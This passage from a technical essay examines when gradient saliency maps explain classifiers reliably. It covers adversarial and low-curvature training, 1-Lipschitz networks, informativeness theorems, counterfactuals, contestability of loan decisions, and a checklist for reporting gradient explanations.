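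The combination in the last row reduced C by a factor of eleven with almost no loss of accuracy. Its gradients were also about ten times steadier than the ordinary network's when Srinivas and colleagues added random noise to the images. By the error bound for smooth scores, the radius at a tolerance of 10 per cent is 0.2/C in the steepest direction, so it grew from about 0.0007 to 0.008. The new radius is still small. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing every number in a CIFAR image by one step out of 255 moves the image by 0.22.

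Softplus with ordinary weight decay is much simpler than the low-curvature design, took no extra time, and did as well as that design alone. Adversarial training reduced accuracy only slightly here, but the attacks were weak. The low-curvature design covers convolutional and fully connected layers but not self-attention, so it can't be applied to transformers without changes.

### Networks with a slope of at most 1

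A score is 1-Lipschitz if it never changes by more than the distance the input moves. This limits the gradient's length to 1 but doesn't make the gradient stable, so stability has to come from the way the network is trained. For example, the ripple 0.001·sin(1000x) is 1-Lipschitz, but its slope goes from 1 to −1 within a distance of about 0.003.

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, trained such networks with a loss from optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the least total cost. The loss rewards a large gap between the average scores of two classes and penalises examples that lie too close to the boundary or on the wrong side. Since the slope can't exceed 1, the best way to widen the gap is to let the score rise at the full rate along the routes from one class to the other. Serrurier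 and colleagues proved that the gradient of the optimal score points along these routes. If the classes are far enough apart, the point

x − f(x)∇f(x)

lies exactly on the decision boundary, and no boundary point is closer.

This bears on the complaint that a gradient describes a domain of size zero. Suppose the score is 3. The nearest point on the boundary is then 3 away, and the score has to fall by 3 over that distance. It can't fall faster than 1 per unit, so it must fall at exactly that rate all the way, and the Taylor model is exact from the input to the boundary. This is guaranteed only in that one direction, and a trained network only approximates the optimal score.

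In practice the gain was moderate. Serrurier and colleagues measured instability as 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps of neighbouring inputs. It fell from 0.74 to 0.60 on ImageNet, and from 0.91 to 0.59 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They also correlated the summed importance of groups of pixels with the fall in score when noise replaced those pixels. On ImageNet this correlation rose from 0.004 to 0.240, which is much better but still low. SmoothGrad hardly changed the maps of these networks, as expected if their gradients had little fluctuation left to average out. Accuracy on ImageNet was 67 per cent, or 70 with twice as many parameters, compared with 75 for the ordinary network. Training took three to six times as long.

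### Stability on the input side and the output side

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) tested whether adversarial training improves explanations by several standards. They trained convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (FMNIST), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette in three ways: normally, adversarially, and adversarially with feature-map smoothing. The smoothing step blurs the activations after the network's first block with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the original activations. Reducing fine detail in the activations is meant to reduce it in the gradient too.

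The comparison used plain gradient maps for 1,000 test images from each data set, all classified correctly by all three models. Sparsity is measured with the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels are equally bright and close to 1 if a single pixel has all the brightness. Relative output stability is a measure from Agarwal and colleagues, and lower values are better.

| Data set and measure | Normal | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
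|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST: accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| FMNIST: sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| FMNIST: relative output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10: sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10: relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette: accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette: sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
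| ImageNette: relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser. It also made them more stable, as measured by structural similarity, when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the image, and smoothing improved this further. But relative output stability got worse on all three data sets. Smoothing reversed about two thirds of this deterioration on FMNIST and most of it on ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. The results also depended on the filter. A median filter lowered the FMNIST score to 10.01, better than the normal network's, but made integrated gradients less stable on that data set.

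Bhusal and colleagues conclude that explanations of robust models can fluctuate even when the logits hardly change. The measure they use may exaggerate this, because it divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, which adversarial training is designed to reduce. If the same noise changes a normal network's map by 20 per cent and its logits by 0.4, the ratio is 0.5. If it changes a robust network's map by 10 per cent and its logits by 0.1, the ratio is 1, so the robust network scores twice as badly even though its map changed half as much. The measure also gives great weight to pixels near zero, which are common in sparse maps.

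Their theory covers only a single-layer model, f(x) = H(w·x), so it doesn't settle the matter. They prove that this model's gradient changes by at most max|H″| · ‖w‖²‖x′ − x‖ between inputs x and x′. But each pixel's share of the map stays fixed, as in the similar example of Ghorbani and colleagues, so the theory can't describe bright areas moving around it.

On ImageNette, accuracy fell by 25 points even though pixels could move by only one step out of 255 during training. Lunk and colleagues found that small pixel changes on ImageNet reduced accuracy only a little, so the ImageNette drop may be due to that particular training set-up.

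Bhusal and colleagues also showed the maps for 20 images from FMNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it was sufficient to understand the decision and whether it led them to trust the classification.

| Training | Sufficient | Trust | Chosen as easiest to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
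| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The preference is clear, though even the best ratings are only slightly above the middle of the scale. The study measured what people thought of the maps, not whether the maps helped them predict what the classifier would do. Trust was one point higher with adversarial training than with normal training. But the score in a ROAD deletion test, where higher is better, went from 0.22 to 0.21 on FMNIST and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10.

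### Why robust gradients look meaningful

Tsipras and colleagues noticed in 2018 that the gradients of robust networks show recognisable parts of objects, whereas those of ordinary networks look like noise. They reasoned that people ignore tiny changes to pixels, so a network trained to ignore them too must rely on features more like the ones people use. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) notes that the link between robustness and interpretable maps is strictly true for linear models. For a score w·x, the distance to the boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖, which is the length of x times the absolute cosine of the angle between x and the gradient w. So if two images have the same length, the gradient resembles the one further from the boundary more.

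Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offered a more general explanation. Like Anders and colleagues, they assumed that real images lie near a surface in the space of all possible images. A network needs the part of its gradient along this surface to tell the classes apart, but it can lose the part at right angles to it without making more errors on real images. A penalty on the whole gradient should therefore mostly remove the part at right angles. In Anders and colleagues' loan example, a weak penalty would remove the term that hid the discrimination.

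Srinivas and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 agree with this. As they strengthened the robust training, the networks responded less to changes off the surface, while their response to changes along it at first stayed about the same. With still stronger training, that response fell too, and so did accuracy. The gradients looked most like real image structure at an intermediate strength, so more robustness isn't always better for explanations. They measured this resemblance by comparing each gradient with that of a separate image-generating model. A high similarity shows that a gradient resembles the structure of images, but not that it predicts the classifier's behaviour.

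Much of the other evidence is visual, as *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) pointed out. Serrurier and colleagues did compare their maps with the parts of ImageNet photographs that people had marked as important, and found closer agreement than for any of more than 100 other networks. But they warn that an explanation can make sense to people without reflecting what the prediction was based on.

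In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested gradients on images whose informative part was known, rather than judging them by appearance. Each image had two blocks, one showing a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other a meaningless pattern, with the digit placed at random at the top or bottom. The networks were 99.99 per cent accurate, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction. The gradients of ordinary networks nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients of ordinary networks also highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues concluded that an ordinary network's gradient for one image also highlights places where the evidence appears in other images.

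This is good evidence that robust gradients can be more faithful as well as clearer. The ordinary gradient can still be accurate for small changes. An ordinary network may well respond to a faint trace of a digit drawn over the pattern, even though removing the pattern has no effect.

### When retraining is an option

These methods are useful to a developer who has not yet chosen a model and can weigh steadier gradients against accuracy and training time. The CIFAR-100 results suggest that a low-curvature network with a gradient penalty offers the best tradeoff for convolutional networks, since it lost almost no accuracy. Strong adversarial training is easier to justify when attacks are already a threat.

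Training a robust classifier can't explain a different model that is already in use. If a bank's current classifier has refused a loan, the bank can't explain the refusal by showing the applicant the gradient of a newly trained robust classifier, even if both would have refused. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the robust and standard classifiers agree on about 95 per cent of ordinary inputs, but the robust one's gradient is nonzero only for the first feature, which the standard one doesn't use.

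## Deciding what a gradient explanation allows one to conclude

A bank that explains a refusal with the gradient of its classifier gives the applicant true information, but the applicant will want to infer more from it, such as whether a slightly higher income would have led to approval. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, which Eric Günther, Balázs Szabados and colleagues revised in November 2026, works out when an explanation supports any such inference.

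### Narrowing the possibilities

The framework first represents what the recipient already knows as a class of functions that the classifier might compute. When the recipient learns the prediction at the input x₀, only the functions with that value at x₀ remain possible, and these form a set P. When the recipient also learns the explanation, the functions that remain are those in P that would receive the same explanation at x₀, and these form a set E.

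The explanation is informative if, when other inputs are drawn at random, there is a chance that some function in P gives them scores that no function in E can match. If E always contains a function that matches them, the explanation is uninformative, because the recipient knows no more about other inputs than they would from the prediction alone.

An explanation can make E smaller than P and still be uninformative. Suppose the recipient knows that the classifier is a shallow decision tree and learns that its gradient at x₀ is zero. This excludes trees with a threshold exactly at x₀. But moving such a threshold slightly gives a tree with a zero gradient at x₀ and the same predictions at all the sampled inputs, so the recipient has learned nothing useful. An explanation is also uninformative if the recipient already knows its content, as when someone who knows that the score is linear with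 gradient (1, 1) is told the gradient.

### From straight lines to differentiable functions

Suppose the recipient knows that the score is a linear function of one feature, that the score is 0.5 when the feature is 0.5, and that the gradient there is 1. These facts determine the whole function, so the score must be 0.6 when the feature is 0.6.

If the recipient knows only that the score stays within 0.01 of *some* straight line, the gradient loses its value. The function

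0.5 − 3(x − 0.5) + 0.004·sin(1000(x − 0.5))

also has the value 0.5 and the gradient 1 at x = 0.5, because the line contributes −3 to the slope and the ripple contributes 4. But its score at 0.6 is about 0.2. A suitable ripple can give any other line through the known prediction the same gradient, so the gradient excludes none of them.

Günther and colleagues extend this to much larger classes of functions in their Theorem 5.2. Gradient explanations are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions and for the class of all polynomials, even if the recipient knows a limit on the length of the gradient. They become informative if the recipient also knows a limit β on curvature, meaning that the gradients at any two inputs x and y differ by at most β‖x − y‖. For polynomials, limits on the degree and the coefficients are enough.

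The proof of the negative part takes any function g that fits the known prediction. A random sample almost never includes x₀ itself, so some small ball around x₀ contains none of the sampled inputs. Inside that ball, one can add the ripple

(1/k) · sin(k(∇f(x₀) − ∇g(x₀))·(x − x₀)) · φ(x),

where φ is 1 at x₀ and fades to 0 at the edge of the ball. The ripple gives g the reported gradient, and a large k keeps it as low as one likes. The scores at the sampled inputs do not change, so the gradient has excluded nothing about them. A curvature limit blocks this trick. If two functions have different gradients at x₀ and neither can turn quickly, their scores must differ over a whole region around x₀, and a random input has some chance of landing there.

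A loan classifier with one feature shows how much the curvature limit adds. It approves scores of 0.5 or more and gives an applicant a score of 0.40. The bank reports a gradient of 1, and the applicant knows that the slope is always between −2 and 2. With a curvature limit of 4, the error bound for smooth scores applies, so the score lies within 2d² of 0.40 + d after the feature increases by d. The table gives the range of possible scores.

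| Increase in the feature | Prediction only | Prediction and gradient | Prediction, gradient and curvature limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.445 to 0.455 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.480 to 0.520 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 0.505 to 0.595 |

The gradient alone does not narrow the possibilities, because the score could start out rising at 1 per unit and almost immediately begin falling at 2 per unit. With the curvature limit, the applicant can be certain that an increase of 0.15 would lead to approval.

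A curvature limit can also be too large to be useful. With a limit of 10,000, the error bound at a distance of 0.10 is 50, which is useless for a score between 0 and 1. The gradient still counts as informative because it restricts the score very close to the input. Günther and colleagues therefore call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

The bank can report the gradient with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius, without having to limit the curvature everywhere. Günther and colleagues prove that this combination is informative even if the recipient knows only a limit on the function's slope elsewhere. For the small ReLU network at (3, 2), the radius is 0.71 and the limit is zero, because the gradient is constant up to the nearest crease. Training a model for low curvature makes such a limit easier to achieve, but an average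 curvature measured on test data does not guarantee one.

### What the theorem adds to the 2019 objection

Mittelstadt and colleagues wrote that people given an approximation must know where it holds. The theorem shows that, for the gradient, the missing information is a bound on the model's curvature. This bound also limits both faults they suspected, instability and weak prediction.

The results also count against blaming the gradient's problems on its domain of size zero. SHAP, the family of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP, uses scores at inputs far from x₀. Yet Günther and colleagues prove that the usual version of SHAP is uninformative over decision trees of unlimited depth, and informative once the recipient knows a limit on the depth. So a larger domain doesn't remove the need to know something about the model.

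The negative results are about what one can conclude with certainty, so a conclusion must hold for every function in the class, including those with a ripple that would make it false. A trained classifier may be much smoother than these functions, and someone with good reason to think so can learn from its gradient. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning to future work. They also consider only tabular data, and their theorem on gradients assumes that random inputs can fall in any part of the input space, which is not true of photographs.

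### Which methods the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a related result, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, about methods that are both complete and linear. A *complete* method gives contributions that add up to the score minus the average score over a baseline. If the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a *linear* method gives each feature the contribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. People often apply the result too widely. Sarpong and Commey, for instance, describe it as a limit on every feature-attribution method.

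The theorem applies when someone uses a feature's contribution to decide between two descriptions of the model near the input, such as "the score rises with this feature" and "the score falls with this feature". For sufficiently flexible models, no rule based on the contribution is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. For example, the one-feature scores 0.5x and 1.5x − x² are both 0 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 therefore gives the feature a contribution of 0.5 at x = 1 in both cases, but the first score is rising there and the second is falling. The gradients at x = 1 are 0.5 and −0.5, so they do distinguish the two scores.

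Bilodeau and colleagues also state that the gradient always shows whether a score is sensitive to a feature, provided the changes are small enough. How small they must be depends on the model, so this need not conflict with Theorem 5.2. For example, the scores 0 and 100x² both have gradient 0 at x = 0, but at x = 0.1 the second is 1. The paper's formal statement uses one size of change for a whole class of models, which is too strong unless something like a curvature limit holds across the class.

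Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on five tabular and three image data sets. The task was to tell from an explanation whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, for changes of up to 10 per cent of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to chance on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the tabular models were closer to linear. They add that a user without strong knowledge of the model cannot know in advance whether a method will work.

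Running the model on changed inputs does work, but it can take many runs. Suppose a watermark covers ten pixels of an X-ray, and the model's score never changes by more than the distance the input moves. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether changing those pixels by 5 per cent can move the score by more than 1 per cent. The test would detect such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms.

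### Naming a different input

The machine-learning literature mostly uses the name counterfactual explanations for the contrastive explanations that Mittelstadt and colleagues preferred, which name an alternative input with a different outcome. In the method that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed, a program searches for an input c that makes

λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

small. Here T is the desired score, d measures how far c is from the original input x, and a large λ forces the score close to T.

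In the loan tree, the applicant who earns 29,000 learns nothing from a gradient of zero, but a counterfactual explanation would give two exact figures, an income of 30,000 and a score of 0.7. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledged that a single counterfactual may be irrelevant to what the person wants to know.

Günther and colleagues also found that a counterfactual is uninformative over deep trees, continuous functions and differentiable functions if it can be *any* input with a different label, because inputs right beside it may have any label. As with gradients, restricting the model fixes this. Suppose the classifier approves scores of 0.5 or more, the counterfactual has a score of 0.6, and the score never changes by more than 2 per unit of distance. Then the classifier also approves every input within 0.05 of the counterfactual.

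A counterfactual that is provably the *nearest* input with a different label needs no such limit. If an applicant earns 28,000 and the nearest income that leads to approval is 30,000, the classifier refuses every income in between. But the programs used in practice search heuristically, so they can't guarantee that there is no nearer counterfactual. Finding the smallest change to a single feature doesn't guarantee this either, since a smaller change spread over several features may also change the label.

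These results understate the value of counterfactuals in one respect, because informativeness is defined over random inputs, which almost never coincide with the input that a counterfactual gives. An applicant may be able to reach that input exactly, and then they need the exact result there, which the gradient doesn't give for any input other than the one being explained.

### What a gradient can be used for

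An expert debugging a classifier can use the gradient to form hypotheses about what the classifier depends on. Mittelstadt and colleagues and Günther and colleagues both accept this use, and a misleading gradient does little harm when the expert can run the model again to check. A non-zero derivative with respect to a watermark pixel proves that the classifier depends on that pixel, but a zero derivative doesn't rule out dependence, because the score may be saturated.

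Gradients at many randomly sampled inputs can reveal trends. For the rippled line x + 0.1 sin(100x), the mean of 10,000 gradients at random inputs from a unit interval has a standard error of about 0.07, small enough to recover the trend of about 1. This is compatible with another theorem of Günther and colleagues, which shows that over the same large classes any finite number of gradients is as uninformative as one. A function could have misleading gradients at exactly the inputs examined, but this is very unlikely if those inputs are a random sample. The toxicophore results of Baehrens and colleagues were sound evidence for the same reason, though only about the trend.

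Gradients give weaker support for advice on what to change. Huang and Grote (2026) call such advice recourse in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, and give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. The applicant needs to know the effect of a whole internship, but the gradient describes only the effect of an infinitesimal change. A gradient can suggest which changes to try, but someone must then run the classifier on the changed application. Even that result covers only the change as entered. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading attributions as causal effects. The warning applies here because a person who earns more will usually pay more tax too, while the partial derivative with respect to income holds the tax fixed.

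The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions after they are made. Huang and Grote argue that contesting a decision requires enough information to demand that it be revoked. They doubt that even counterfactuals provide this, because counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data or the computation. A gradient is no better at finding such errors. If the bank recorded an applicant's income as 19,000 when it was 29,000, the gradient at the wrong record may still look reasonable.

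*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes further and argues that explanations computed after the fact cannot support a genuine challenge to a decision, because they have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind the output. That is too strong for the gradient, which is an exact derivative of the score, but very different decision rules can have the same gradient at one input. Accuracy matters more when someone contests a decision than in debugging, because the person affected usually can't check the explanation. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which found no single best attribution method in its comparison on tabular data, warns of harm when people contest decisions with plausible but inaccurate explanations.

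Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of changes on the model. Such tests would expose the discriminating bank in the example of Anders and colleagues, where an added tax term made gender look irrelevant in the gradient. If a woman resubmits her application with only the gender changed, the logit rises by 1.8, as it did before the tax term was added. So a gradient can give grounds for challenging a decision, but a harmless-looking gradient can't be used to defend it. Test queries should describe plausible applicants, because Sarpong and Commey describe classifiers that discriminate against real people but behave fairly on the unrealistic inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP generate.

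### What to report beside a gradient

Sarpong and Commey suggest a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions, which they do not present as an agreed standard. The first seven items cover the model and the score, the features and how the study displays them, the baseline, how features are changed or removed, the path or sampling scheme, the mathematical properties of the method, and any approximation. The last three are sanity checks, a test of accuracy or stability, and known failures that may apply.

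A plain gradient has no baseline or path to report, but the report should give more detail on how far from the input the gradient holds. This includes the tolerance, the directions tested, and whether the radius is guaranteed or was only found by search. A radius found by search is evidence about the model, but it is not the kind of bound that Theorem 5.2 requires. If the analyst smoothed the gradient, the report should also give the width of the noise and the number of samples.

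A report that gives an infidelity should also give the infidelity for zero weights, which Sarpong and Commey leave out of their worked example for a credit-risk model. For the small ReLU network at (3, 2), a report could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | The logit S, which is 10 at this input |
| Gradient | (4, −5), in the original units, with signs kept |
| Smoothing | None |
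| Guaranteed radius | Exact for every change shorter than 0.71, the distance to the nearest crease |
| Tested radius | Error first reaches 10% at 0.73, when both features fall equally; seven directions tested |
| Stability | Constant up to 0.71; changes to (6, −3) at some inputs within a distance of 1 |
| Accuracy for large changes | Infidelity of 24 when one or both features go to zero, against 88 for zero weights |
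| Known failure | If both features fall by 1, the gradient predicts a score of 11, but the score is 9 |
| Not tested | Retraining, randomised weights |

From this report, a reader can conclude that raising x₁ by 0.5 adds exactly 2 to the score. For a change longer than 0.71 in an untested direction, the reader should run the network.
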